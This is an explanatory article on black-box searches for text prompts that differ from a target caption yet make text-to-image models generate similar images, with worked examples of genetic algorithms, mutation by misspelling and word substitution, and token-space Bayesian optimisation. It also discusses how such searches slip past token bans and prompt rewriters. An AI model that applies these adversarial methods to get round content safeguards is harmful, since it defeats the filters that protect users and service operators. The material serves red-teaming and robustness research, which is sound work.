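# Finding unlike text prompts that produce similar images, without access to the model's gradients

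## What is being searched for, and what can the searcher see?

A text-to-image model takes a written prompt and some random noise and returns an image. Most research on these models examines whether the image fits the prompt. One can also start from an image and look for prompts that produce it, including sentences that nobody would use to describe it. Two prompts form a collision if they are very different as text but produce similar images. Finding a collision for a chosen image requires a search, which is harder when the model is available only through a commercial service that returns images and very little else.

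*RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a collision found by searching for a prompt whose image would match the caption "a clock that is on the side of a tower". The search produced "a cassavas that is on the side of a towe r", stray space included, and DALL·E mini generated a clock on a tower from it. The two texts have similar wording, since eight of the caption's ten words are unchanged and "towe r" is easy to read as "tower". But the image still shows a clock even though the prompt replaces "clock" with "cassavas", the name of a starchy root.

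### From prompt to picture

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. DALL·E mini's list has 50,264 entries, according to Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, an account by the model's makers. The stray space in "towe r" prevents the letters from becoming the single token "tower". A text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers), which steer an image generator. The generator works on a compressed form of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels.

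The image generator introduces randomness. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model with public weights, starts from an array of random numbers determined by a number called the seed. A network removes the noise from this array over a series of steps, and at each step a mechanism called cross-attention feeds in the vectors from the prompt (Du, Li and colleagues, *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, 2023). This design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Running the same model with the same settings and prompt reproduces a picture only if the seed is also the same.

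DALL·E mini's randomness comes instead from drawing 256 image tokens one after another, with probabilities that depend on the caption and the tokens already drawn. Pictures from the same prompt vary in quality, so its makers generated 128 for each prompt and kept the best eight.

The same prompt can produce many different pictures. "A clock that is on the side of a tower" doesn't specify the brickwork, the weather or the time on the dial. How much the pictures vary depends on the model, and in recent fast models they can vary surprisingly little. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) generated four pictures per prompt with two such models, SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, and estimated that each model's sets contained about two effectively different pictures on average. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) links this reduced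 variety to distillation, which trains a model to finish a picture in a few steps. A single picture is decent evidence about a prompt if the model's pictures vary little, but if they vary widely, one lucky random seed can make a useless prompt look successful.

Current models keep this general layout with newer parts. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes text encoders that are language models, sometimes large ones. It also notes that production systems use another language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the encoder.

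### Putting a number on likeness

A search program needs a score for how similar two pictures are, because it cannot directly recognize that both show a clock. The score usually comes from embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text or image, and a good embedding model gives similar things vectors that point in similar directions.

Liu and colleagues took theirs from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues published in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 image–text pairs, moving the two embeddings of each true pair closer together and those of the billion or so false pairings in the batch further apart. As a result, the embedding of a photograph of a tower clock should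 lie closer to that of the words "a tower clock" than to that of "a bowl of soup".

Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the target image has the embedding (3, 4) and the candidate's image has (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the target prompt has the embedding (5, 0) and the candidate prompt has (3, 4), their similarity is 15/25, or 0.6, and the text distance, one minus the similarity, is 0.4.

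Such numbers mean little without a baseline. Abdulrahman and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between encodings of unrelated words, as the generator receives them. It was 0.47 for the T5 encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 0.81 in FLUX.2-klein and 0.91 in Qwen-Image-2.1. A cosine of 0.85 would suggest that two prompts are closely related in the T5 encoder, but would not suggest any relation in Qwen-Image-2.1.

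### The search problem

Liu and colleagues wrote the task as an optimisation problem with one condition:

maximise Sᵢ(G(x∗), yₜ) over prompts x∗, subject to Dₜ(x∗, xₜ) > η

Here yₜ is the target image and xₜ is the target prompt, an ordinary sentence that describes it. The candidate prompt is x∗, and G is the text-to-image model, so G(x∗) is the image it generates from x∗. Sᵢ is the cosine similarity of two images' CLIP embeddings, and Dₜ is the text distance, also computed with CLIP. The threshold η (eta) is the smallest text distance the searcher will accept. In the toy example above, the candidate passes if η is 0.3 but fails if η is 0.5, no matter how closely its image matches the target.

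Without the condition, the search could return the target prompt itself or a slightly better description of the picture. The image score is also needed, because otherwise any unrelated sentence would do. Liu and colleagues start from such a sentence. In one of their examples, the target is a clock flying in a blue sky and the starting text describes a parked red double-decker bus. This text meets the condition but produces the wrong picture, so the search has to find text that meets the condition and produces a picture similar to the target. The program saves a candidate only if it meets the condition and its image similarity clears a separate threshold.

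The formula simplifies the problem in two ways. It treats G(x∗) as one picture, although a prompt can produce a range of them. It also measures distance from a single sentence. Liu and colleagues took their targets from Microsoft COCO, where every image has five human-written descriptions, and a candidate can be far from one description but close to another. A candidate that is far enough from xₜ may therefore still describe the picture.

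Collisions also occur without any search. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, can produce nearly the same image from unrelated prompts that contain unknown terms. Nobody chose that image beforehand, whereas the searcher in the problem above starts with a fixed target.

### Small changes and prompt inversion

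In a collision, a large change to the prompt produces only a small change in the picture. Most work on fooling machine-learning models looks for the opposite, an adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's output. For example, Du and colleagues changed "peak" to "peafowl" in a long sentence describing a mountain, and Stable Diffusion drew the bird instead of the mountain. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) has the same aim but uses a more recent search method. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) studied the equivalent of these collisions in language models and called them the "inverse" of adversarial examples.

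Prompt inversion, which means finding a prompt that reproduces a given image, is much closer to this task. *PROVE* (2026) lists prompt engineering and tracing the origin of images among its uses. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) maximise the similarity between the target image and the candidate prompt's images, much as Liu and colleagues do, but average it over several random images per prompt. They set no minimum text distance. Their program uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to describe the target, and then improves the descriptions. The better the program works, the more plainly its prompts describe the picture, which a collision search must avoid. The two tasks still share most of their methods, and adding a minimum text distance to an inversion method turns it into a collision search.

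### What the searcher can see

The search method depends on what the searcher can see of G. With full access, which the security literature calls white-box access, the searcher has the model's architecture and weights and can compute anything that depends on them. With black-box access, the searcher can only submit prompts and look at the images. NIST also recognises intermediate gray-box cases, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

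A black-box search on a classifier can often use the confidence scores that the classifier returns with each answer. An image generator returns no such score, as Liu and colleagues point out, so the searcher has to compute one. This is easy with CLIP, because its weights are public and the searcher can run it on their own computer.

Another option is to search on a substitute model and then try the results on the real one. Liu and colleagues did this for DALL·E 2. OpenAI gave each account only 15 free credits, and the first round of the search required 300 prompts, so they searched on a public replica from the open-source group LAION and then submitted the finished prompts to the real service. Their results for Imagen, Google's model, come from a public reimplementation. In both cases they used only black-box queries, although anyone could download the model's weights. This is a fair simulation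 of the black-box setting, but they did not run the search on the commercial product itself.

Even full access to the model does not make the search straightforward, because words cannot be adjusted by small amounts. A gradient gives, for each number in the input, how much the score would rise if that number grew slightly. This works well for pixels, since a slightly altered image is still an image, but there is no word one per cent of the way from "clock" to "cassavas". A searcher with the weights can compute a gradient for the vector that represents a word, but a step along that gradient will usually land on a vector that represents no word.

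Du and colleagues got around this by replacing the choice of a word with a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, adjusting the weights using gradients, and then drawing actual words from the adjusted weights. This method needs access to the model's internals, and Buchnick and colleagues note that even with that access, computing gradients through the whole generation process is not trivial.

OpenAI's commercial interface gives the searcher neither gradients nor embeddings. *Images*, its reference page for developers, lists three fields for a returned image: the image data, a web address and a revised prompt. OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that a language model automatically rewrites the user's prompt when the image tool runs. G is therefore a rewriter followed by a generator, and the rewriter may well change "towe r" back to "tower" before the image is generated. The searcher can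 see such changes in the revised prompt.

Without gradients, the searcher has to use trial and error, and each trial uses a query. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 8 × 10⁴⁶ different sequences of ten tokens, so the searcher has to use the scores of earlier prompts to choose which ones to try next.

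## How does an evolutionary search find such prompts?

An evolutionary search, or genetic algorithm, works on a group of candidate prompts at once. The program gives each candidate a score, called its fitness, and discards those with the lowest scores. It then combines pairs of the remaining prompts (crossover), changes some of the results at random (mutation) and repeats the process with the new group. None of these steps needs a gradient, so the method works on any model that returns images.

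Liu and colleagues built their search largely from parts that other researchers had developed for different kinds of model. Its word changes resemble those in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), where Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues replaced words in film reviews until a classifier mistook a negative review for a positive one, or the reverse. Their genetic search succeeded on 97% of the reviews, compared with 52% when they repeatedly made the same kind of change to a single text, always taking the best replacement, so keeping a population helped. The rule for how often to mutate comes from *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), where Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues added noise to speech recordings until a speech-recognition system transcribed a phrase of their choice.

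### The main loop

In the demonstration that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) published with their code, the target prompt describes a red and white boat on a lake and the starting text describes cows grazing on grass. The program then goes through these steps:

1. Mutate the starting text 300 times to make the first group of candidates.
2. Generate an image from each candidate. Its fitness is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of that image and the target image.
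3. Keep the 25 fittest candidates as parents and discard the rest.
4. Update the mutation probability, which starts at 0.8.
5. Draw two parents at random, with a slight preference for fitter ones, and combine their words into a child. Mutate the child with the current probability. Repeat until there are 50 children.
6. Save every child whose image similarity and text distance both exceed their thresholds.
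7. Go back to step 2 with the 50 children, until the program reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The first round discards 275 of the 300 candidates, and each later round discards half of the group. Most small changes to a sentence about cows still produce images of cows, but a large first group makes it more likely that a few candidates produce something closer to a boat.

The children replace their parents completely, so a very good parent disappears even if all its children are worse. Alzantot and colleagues avoid this by copying the best candidate into the next round unchanged. Buchnick and colleagues put parents and children into one pool and keep the best. The list of saved prompts in step 6 gives only partial protection, because it includes only prompts that pass both thresholds.

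### How the words change

Mutation begins by choosing a word. Changing "the" will rarely matter much, so Liu and colleagues estimate how important each word is. With black-box access, the program deletes one word, generates an image from the shortened sentence, and records how far the fitness moves. It does this for every word in turn. If the fitness drops from 0.70 to 0.50 without "boat", the score for "boat" is 0.20. (In their white-box experiments, a gradient replaces these deletions, and the rest of the search stays the same.)

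The program turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The resulting probabilities are nearly equal. If a ten-word sentence has one word with a score of 0.20 and nine with 0.01, the important word has a 12% chance of selection, compared with 10% if the program ignored importance. The calculation also ignores the direction of the change, so a word that helps the picture is as likely to be removed as one that spoils it. In the published code, choosing words by importance is optional. Since it changes the probabilities so little, it is probably not worth using for a searcher who pays for each image.

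Once it has a word, the program can misspell it in ways that people can usually still read. It can insert a space, or it can swap two letters or delete one, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. It can also replace a letter with a look-alike character, such as the letter o with the digit 0.

The program can also replace one word with another. It looks for related words with Word2vec, a model that gives each word an embedding based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text. Liu and colleagues found that substitutes unrelated to the target made it hard to get closer to the target image. They therefore use the target prompt as a source of substitutes, leaving out words that are too close in meaning to the original. The program uses WordNet, a dictionary database, to remove candidates that are the wrong part of speech, and a language model to remove those that do not fit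 the surrounding words.

The program supplies words close to "boat" and "lake", and the search uses the fitness score to pick out the useful ones, so it does not have to get from cows to boats by luck. This is also why the finished prompts can closely resemble the target prompt despite completely different starting text.

After the last round, the program tidies the saved prompts. It tries different prepositions in different positions and keeps the version that reads most naturally, because Liu and colleagues observed that words such as "on" and "in" affect the image much less than nouns and verbs. It also replaces badly garbled words with milder misspellings. They reason that a model treats all words missing from its dictionary as the same unknown word, so "parnikg" and "paking" should produce the same image. That is true of older models with a fixed list of whole words. But DALL·E mini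 splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so its text encoder receives different tokens for the two misspellings. With such a model, the searcher has to generate another image to check that the tidied prompt still works.

### One generation by hand

The following example uses invented sentences and scores, and six candidates instead of 50. The target prompt is "a white boat on a lake" and the search started from "a brown cow on the grass". After a few rounds the group looks like this:

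| Candidate | Image similarity (fitness) | Text distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| a white dinghy on the grsas | 0.70 | 0.28 | parent |
| a brown dinghy on the grass | 0.61 | 0.33 | parent |
| a brown cow on the lagoon | 0.58 | 0.35 | parent |
| a brown c0w on the grass | 0.47 | 0.57 | discarded |
| a brown cow on the turf | 0.45 | 0.55 | discarded |
| a brwon cow on the grass | 0.44 | 0.56 | discarded |

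The program again uses softmax to decide how often to draw each parent. Raising e to the powers 0.70, 0.61 and 0.58 gives 2.01, 1.84 and 1.79, which add up to 5.64. The probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.32 after rounding. A draw that ignored fitness would give each parent 0.33, so nearly all the selection pressure comes from discarding the lower half. The same is true with 25 parents. If one scores 0.75 and the other 24 score 0.60, the best has a 4.6% chance in each draw instead of 4%.

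A common remedy is to divide the scores by a number below one, the temperature, before applying softmax. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of attacks on language models, uses a temperature of 0.3 in its version of the search by Alzantot and colleagues. That would change the three probabilities to 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, while a temperature of 0.05 would give 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. Buchnick and colleagues instead draw two candidates at random and keep the fitter one, so only the order of the scores matters. The best of 25 candidates would then have an 8% chance of being selected in each draw.

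Next comes the mutation probability, which follows this rule:

new probability = α × old probability + β / |best fitness now − best fitness one round ago|

The searcher sets the constants α and β. Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.002 and the old mutation probability is 0.8. If the best fitness has just risen by 0.02, from 0.68 to 0.70, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.002/0.02, or 0.82. If it had risen by 0.10, the new probability would be 0.74. The probability therefore goes up when progress stalls. Taori and colleagues wanted this because some mutations help only in combination, and if mutations are rare, the first dies out before the second appears.

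The formula breaks down when progress stops. A rise of 0.001 would give a probability of 2.72, and no change at all would cause a division by zero, so a working program has to cap the result at 1 and set a minimum for the divisor. The formula also treats a fall in the best fitness the same as a rise of equal size, and falls happen in a search that discards all its parents.

The program then makes each child by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other with equal probability, as Alzantot and colleagues do. Let the image threshold be 0.75 and the text-distance threshold 0.25.

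| Child | How it arose | Image similarity | Text distance | Saved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a white dinghy on the lagoon | crossover only | 0.81 | 0.17 | no, too close as text |
| a brown dignhy on the lagoon | crossover, then two letters swapped | 0.77 | 0.31 | yes |
| a brown dinghy on the grsas | crossover only | 0.60 | 0.30 | no, wrong image |

The prompt about the white dinghy on the lagoon is an ordinary description of something very like the target, so it isn't a collision and the program doesn't save it. But it stays in the group, and because it has the highest fitness, it will certainly be a parent in the next round. The program uses text distance only to choose which prompts to save, not which ones reproduce. Selection therefore favours increasingly plain descriptions of the target, and only mutation counters this, by avoiding the closest substitutes and adding misspellings.

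### How many images this takes

The first group requires 300 images, and each later generation requires 50. Ten later generations bring the total to 800 images, if the program stores each child's score instead of generating a second image for that child in the next round.

Measuring word importance makes the search much more expensive. For a new ten-word child, the program needs one image from the full sentence and ten from the shortened ones. With a mutation probability of 0.8, about 40 of the 50 children mutate, which adds 440 images per generation if the program tests each of them. The first group needs only 11 extra images, because all its members come from the same sentence. Ten generations then require 311 + 10 × 490, or 5,211 images. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the price of a DALL·E 3 image as 12 US cents. At that price, the search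 costs about $96 without word importance and $625 with it.

Both totals assume one image per candidate, so the top candidate in a group of 50 may have scored highest only because of its random seed. In *VerifyPrompt*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say this randomness is why genetic searches struggle to converge. They average the scores of five images per candidate, while Buchnick and colleagues average three. Using five images per candidate would raise the smaller search above from 800 images to 4,000.

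### Where to put the text distance

Computing the text distance requires no query, so the program could check it first and generate images only for candidates that pass. *TextAttack* similarly treats limits on the text, such as a maximum of 20% of words changed, as constraints separate from the score. In the example above, the program would not generate an image for the white dinghy on the lagoon. However, that prompt may be one misspelling away from a good collision, and an early check would discard it before the search could make that change. Liu and colleagues test only at the end, which uses more queries but keeps such prompts available for further changes.

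Another option is to include the distance in the fitness:

fitness = image similarity + λ × text distance

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much image similarity the searcher will give up for more distance. With λ at 0.2, the white dinghy on the lagoon scores higher than the brown "dignhy", 0.844 to 0.832. With λ at 0.5, the "dignhy" wins, 0.925 to 0.895. With λ at 2, "a brown c0w on the grass" beats both with 1.61, although its image shows a cow. The right weight depends on the scales of similarity and distance, which vary between embedding models, so the searcher must find it by experiment. Guo and colleagues use weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two aims of their search.

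A one-sided penalty fits the original problem better. It subtracts something only when a prompt is too close to the target prompt:

fitness = image similarity − λ × (shortfall below the distance threshold)

The threshold in the example is 0.25, so the prompt with the white dinghy on the lagoon falls short by 0.08. With λ at 1, its fitness drops to 0.73, while the "dignhy" prompt has no shortfall and keeps its 0.77. Once a prompt meets the threshold, moving further away doesn't raise its fitness, so the search can concentrate on matching the image.

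Both formulas require the searcher to choose a weight in advance. The searcher can avoid this by keeping all the best compromises. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on both aims and better on at least one. The prompts that no other prompt dominates form the Pareto front. *MOPrompt* (2025), an evolutionary search for language-model prompts, explains the term in the same way. In the example, the prompt with "dignhy" dominates the child with "grsas" because its image is closer to the target and its text is further away. Five of the nine prompts in the two tables are on the front, ranging from the white dinghy on the lagoon, whose image is closest to the target, to the prompt with "c0w", whose text is furthest away.

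NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for optimizing several aims at once, searches for a front whose members are well spread out. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020) applied this kind of search to text classifiers. A front is useful when nobody knows what text distance should count as "far", because the searcher can look at the compromises before setting a threshold. But the program also uses queries on prompts like "c0w", which are on the front only because they have nothing to do with the target.

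Some evidence on whether this helps comes from Guo and colleagues, who wanted to identify the model an online service actually runs. They searched for prompts that make one model draw the wrong thing while other models draw the right thing. When the model was DALL·E 3, prompts from a plain genetic algorithm led to the correct answer 29% of the time and prompts from NSGA-II 69% of the time, using 1,562 and 1,781 queries respectively. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, both reached about 81%, but NSGA-II needed 721 queries instead of 1,047. Their second objective was to make the prompt work on only one model, so the results may not carry over to a search that uses text distance instead, but they suggest that a front is worth trying in a collision search.

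### Results

Liu and colleagues measured success with a separate model, ViLT, which matches images with captions. For each image, ViLT ranked the target prompt against 99 randomly chosen captions that did not match. The table shows how often the target prompt ranked first and how often it ranked in the top three.

| Model and version of the search | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
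| DALL·E mini | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DALL·E 2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Imagen (public reimplementation) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DALL·E mini, larger run | 45 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| DALL·E mini, random mutation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DALL·E mini, GloVe substitutes | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DALL·E mini, WordNet substitutes | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The success rates are high, and the run of 50 shows that the first ten prompts for DALL·E mini were not a fluke. Ten trials are too few to rank the three models. Hand-made prompts, used for comparison, succeeded between three and eight times out of ten on DALL·E mini. The test is also fairly lenient. To beat 99 random captions, an image for the tower-clock caption has to look more like a clock on a tower than a pizza or a surfer, but it doesn't have to match the target image in detail.

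The choice of target image made little difference. When the search ran again with ten different target images that had the same meaning, an average of 9.7 out of 10 prompts for DALL·E mini succeeded.

The random mutation version, which could insert, swap and delete characters but could not substitute words, had no successes on DALL·E mini. Misspelling a sentence about cows will hardly ever turn it into one that produces a boat, however well the program selects. The same version succeeded in 7 and 1 of 10 cases on two older models, so misspellings are sometimes enough, but on DALL·E mini success seems to depend almost entirely on word substitution. The source of the substitute words also matters. Word2vec, the standard choice, did better than GloVe, another set of word embeddings, and much better than WordNet, whose entries are organised by meaning. Liu and colleagues suspect that Word2vec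 did better because of its larger vocabulary.

The published tables have a column headed "semantic distance", which can mislead readers. According to the accompanying description, the values are cosine similarities between the found prompt and the target prompt, computed with a model called Universal Sentence Encoder. The value of 0.27 for DALL·E mini therefore means that the texts are far apart. A reader who took it for a distance would wrongly infer a similarity of 0.73.

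The reported perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, is 420.16 both for the prompts found on DALL·E mini and for those found on DM-GAN, one of the older models. Two sets of ten prompts found on different models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places, so one of the figures is probably a copying error. This doesn't affect the success counts. The larger run on DALL·E mini gave a perplexity of 640.78.

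The prompts are less strange than one would expect from the similarity figures. At least ten of the prompts illustrated in the paper contain a misspelled or broken word, and most of these words are easy to read. "A hoesse is standing on gra ss" suggests a horse on grass, and "a tran is passing through a villa ge" suggests a train in a village. For the target prompt "a clock is flying in the blue sky", the search found "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe", which leaves six of the eight words unchanged and misspells "clock" recognizably.

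Some of the rare words are quite good descriptions. A zeedonk, in "Zeedonk is on the side of a hill", is a cross between a zebra and a donkey, Baruntse is a mountain in Nepal, and a chinkapin is a kind of tree. Few, if any, of the illustrated prompts would strike a reader as unrelated to the image. The experiments show that the search reliably finds disguised or indirect descriptions, which is a weaker result than finding unrelated text that produces the target image.

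Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, ran the same search under stricter rules. They took 100 ordinary prompts and tried to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw one of ten other things, such as a toucan, a pizza or a tractor. The search could either replace words other than nouns or add five tokens at the end, but could not use words closely related to the target. Its success rate over ten images per prompt was 4.6% with replacement and 2.9% with added tokens, compared with 0.3% for the unchanged prompts.

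The ban removed much of the material the search normally uses to build prompts, and keeping the nouns left the old subject in the sentence. Suitable prompts did exist under these rules, because a method by Zhang and colleagues that used gradients from the text encoder reached 44.8% and 35.1%, but the genetic search didn't find them. Zhang and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, on a different model, so the exact gap may not be reliable, but a drop from nine in ten to one in twenty is too large to ignore.

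### Filling in slots

Zhu and colleagues gave their genetic algorithm much less freedom. Each prompt is a fixed sentence about an animal with slots for details such as number, colour, gesture, background and weather. The weather slot has eight options, including "sunny", "foggy" and "humid". Crossover takes the word for each slot from one parent or the other, and mutation occasionally swaps a word for another of the same type. Every prompt is therefore readable and correctly spelled.

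This search was designed to fool an image classifier. The prompt explicitly asks for an animal, such as a cat, the text-to-image model draws it, and the search looks for details in the prompt that make the classifier mislabel the image. The fitness is the share of images the classifier gets wrong, plus 0.1 times the CLIP similarity between the image and a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". The second term keeps the animal recognisable. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the images showed the right animal, and the average was 8.1 out of 10 with the term and 3.3 without it.

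With 20 prompts per animal and eight generations, the classifier got 84.7% of the images wrong on average, compared with 36.5% when the words were random. To save queries, the program also permanently removes two words from its vocabulary in every generation, chosen at random from the worst prompt. This cut the number of queries needed to reach a 70% error rate from 201 to 127. The method can remove a useful word that happened to be in the worst prompt, but with so few options per slot the saving seems worth the risk.

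A collision search could use the same slots and shrinking vocabulary. The searcher would leave the target's words out of the lists and use similarity to the target image as the fitness. This would rule out disguised spellings, but the search space would be far smaller and might not contain a collision.

### Searches from 2026

Two evolutionary searches from 2026 have improved on parts of this method, but neither includes a text-distance term. Buchnick and colleagues leave crossover and mutation to a vision-language model that looks at the target image while it rewrites the prompts. They keep ten prompts for five generations, for a total of 60 prompts and 180 images, which is fewer than Liu and colleagues use in their first round alone. To test whether evolution helped, they also had the model write 60 descriptions at once and picked the best. The evolved prompts had the higher CLIP similarity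 for 455 of 500 target images. People comparing the results preferred the evolved prompts by a narrower margin, in 521 of 956 cases. The search needs so few prompts and images largely because it starts with a good description of the target, which a collision search can't do.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) use a program that changes prompts through their token embeddings. A tokenizer's numbering is unrelated to meaning, so swapping a token for a random one can undo the search's progress. Crossover picks a point on the line between the two parents' embeddings at each position, and mutation moves that point part of the way towards a random token's embedding. The program then replaces each point with the nearest real token. A child competes only with the parent it most resembles and replaces it only if the child scores higher, which preserves good prompts and keeps the group varied.

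One evolutionary search is meant to find details that a set of images shows but the prompt leaves out, such as a top hat in pictures of Einstein in a Paris café. Each candidate text's fitness is its CLIP similarity to the existing images, so scoring it takes one pass through a text encoder and no image generation. This allows much larger populations. Adding a text-distance term would add almost no computation. The searcher would still have to try the finished prompts on the text-to-image model, because a text that CLIP places near an image will not necessarily make the model generate it.

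## Which other searches work without gradients?

Engineers have good methods besides evolution for improving something when each trial takes a lot of time or money and returns only a score, for example when they tune a robot's controller. Most of these methods adjust numbers, but a prompt consists of words. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches among vectors and converts each one to words before generating an image. Later methods search among words directly and use a language model to write the prompts.

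### Searching among vectors

CLIP's text encoder has an embedding of 768 numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Maus and colleagues look for prompts of four tokens, so each candidate is a list of 4 × 768, or 3,072, numbers. The program scores a candidate in these steps:

1. Replace each of the four vectors with the nearest permitted token, using ordinary straight-line distance.
2. Submit the resulting text to the text-to-image model and generate five images.
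3. Run each image through ResNet18, an image classifier that gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as "violin" or "goldfinch".
4. Take the negative logarithm of the target category's probability in each image, and average the five values. This average is the loss, which the search tries to make as small as possible.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "piano" at (2, 3), "lake" at (1, 2) and "stone" at (4, 1). A candidate vector of (1.8, 2.6) is 0.45 from "piano", 1.0 from "lake" and 2.7 from "stone", so it becomes "piano". If the searcher bans "piano", the same vector becomes "lake".

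This conversion, called token space projection, means every image comes from text a user could type. It also makes the search harder, because small moves often leave the text unchanged. With "piano" banned, a move from (1.8, 2.6) to (1.6, 2.4) still gives "lake", and the five new images differ from the old ones only because their seeds differ.

Because of the logarithm, a single failure raises the loss sharply. If the target has a probability of 0.9 in four images and 0.001 in the fifth, the loss is 1.47. If it has a probability of 0.3 in all five, the loss is lower, at 1.20. The search therefore favours prompts that work moderately well with every seed over prompts that work very well with most seeds but fail with others.

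The target here is a category, not a particular picture. To reproduce a chosen image, a searcher could use one minus the CLIP similarity to that image as the loss and change nothing else in the program.

Maus and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses the same CLIP text encoder, so the search used the model's own token embeddings. The embeddings only organise the search, so they can come from a different model when the encoder is secret, as it may be in a commercial service. In a separate experiment on the language model Vicuna, the same program used embeddings from BERT, an older model, and still found prompts that made Vicuna write nonsense.

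### Choosing the next vectors

The program needs a rule for choosing the next 3,072 numbers from the losses so far. Maus and colleagues tried two.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, developed the simpler rule to fool image classifiers. Their program changes the colour of a randomly placed square in a picture and keeps the change only if it lowers the loss. The squares shrink as the search goes on. The version for prompts works like this:

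1. Choose about a tenth of the 3,072 numbers at random.
2. Make several copies of the current candidate and give each copy new random values in those positions, close to the old ones.
3. Score the copies. If the best copy has a lower loss than the current candidate, it takes the candidate's place.

This version loses part of what made the original efficient. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because many image classifiers process neighbouring pixels together, but neighbouring numbers in a token embedding have no such connection. The step size is also questionable. Maus and colleagues wanted smaller steps towards the end of the search, but their published formula divides the step by the spread of the latest losses, so the steps get larger as the losses become more similar.

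The other rule is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to build a statistical model of the loss. For any untried candidate, the model gives a predicted loss and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then tries a candidate whose predicted loss is low, or one whose loss is uncertain enough that it might be low. This works well when the search is over a few numbers, but with thousands, almost every candidate is uncertain, and the program uses its trials to explore instead of improving on the best candidates it has found.

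Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, addressed this by restricting the search to a box around the best candidate. Their algorithm, TuRBO, can run several boxes at once. With one box, it works as follows:

1. Score some random candidates. Maus and colleagues used 100.
2. Centre a box on the best one and fit the statistical model to the scores.
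3. Draw one plausible version of the loss function from the model, and find the point in the box where that version is lowest.
4. Score this point and update the model.
5. Double the sides of the box after several improvements in a row, and halve them after a long enough run of failures.
6. If the box becomes too small, discard it and start again elsewhere.

In the settings listed by *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023), the box's sides start at 0.8 of each number's full range and double after three improvements in a row. The program restarts when the sides fall below 0.5⁷ of that range, or about 0.008, which takes seven halvings if the box never grows. In a prompt search, the box may become useless before then, because once every point in it converts to the same four tokens, further trials only repeat the same prompt with new seeds.

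TuRBO can save a lot of trials. In a simulated task where a robot pushes objects, it reached a reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 trials, compared with a reported 8.3 after 30,000 trials for an earlier Bayesian method. Lucky scores also affect it less. When scores are noisy, Eriksson and colleagues centre the box on the candidate with the best predicted score rather than the best observed score. In the simpler search, a prompt that happened to get five good seeds can be kept over better prompts.

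Eriksson and colleagues tested problems with up to 200 numbers, far fewer than 3,072, so Maus and colleagues put a small neural network in front of the statistical model to compress the 3,072 numbers to 64. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) also criticises TuRBO for discarding its local model each time a box becomes too small and the search restarts. In a prompt search, each score used to fit that model required generating five images.

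### Banning the obvious tokens

If all tokens are allowed, the search can put the word "lizard" in a prompt for a lizard. To prevent this, Maus and colleagues first try each of the roughly 50,000 tokens on its own. They ban any token that gives the target a natural log probability above −3, which is a probability above about 5%. For dogs, they expect the ban to cover "puppy", "labrador" and dog emojis.

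The token ban depends on what the model generates, unlike the text distance used by Liu and colleagues. It can therefore catch foreign words, names or word fragments that nobody would think to list, as long as the model generates the target from them.

However, the ban allows words obviously related to the target if they don't produce it on their own. One of the published prompts for "ballplayer" contains "players", and one for "aircraft" contains "wwii". Combinations of words are a bigger gap. A ban for fire engines might permit both "fire" and "engine", because on their own they probably give flames and a motor. A searcher who wants a real collision should also measure the text distance of the whole prompt.

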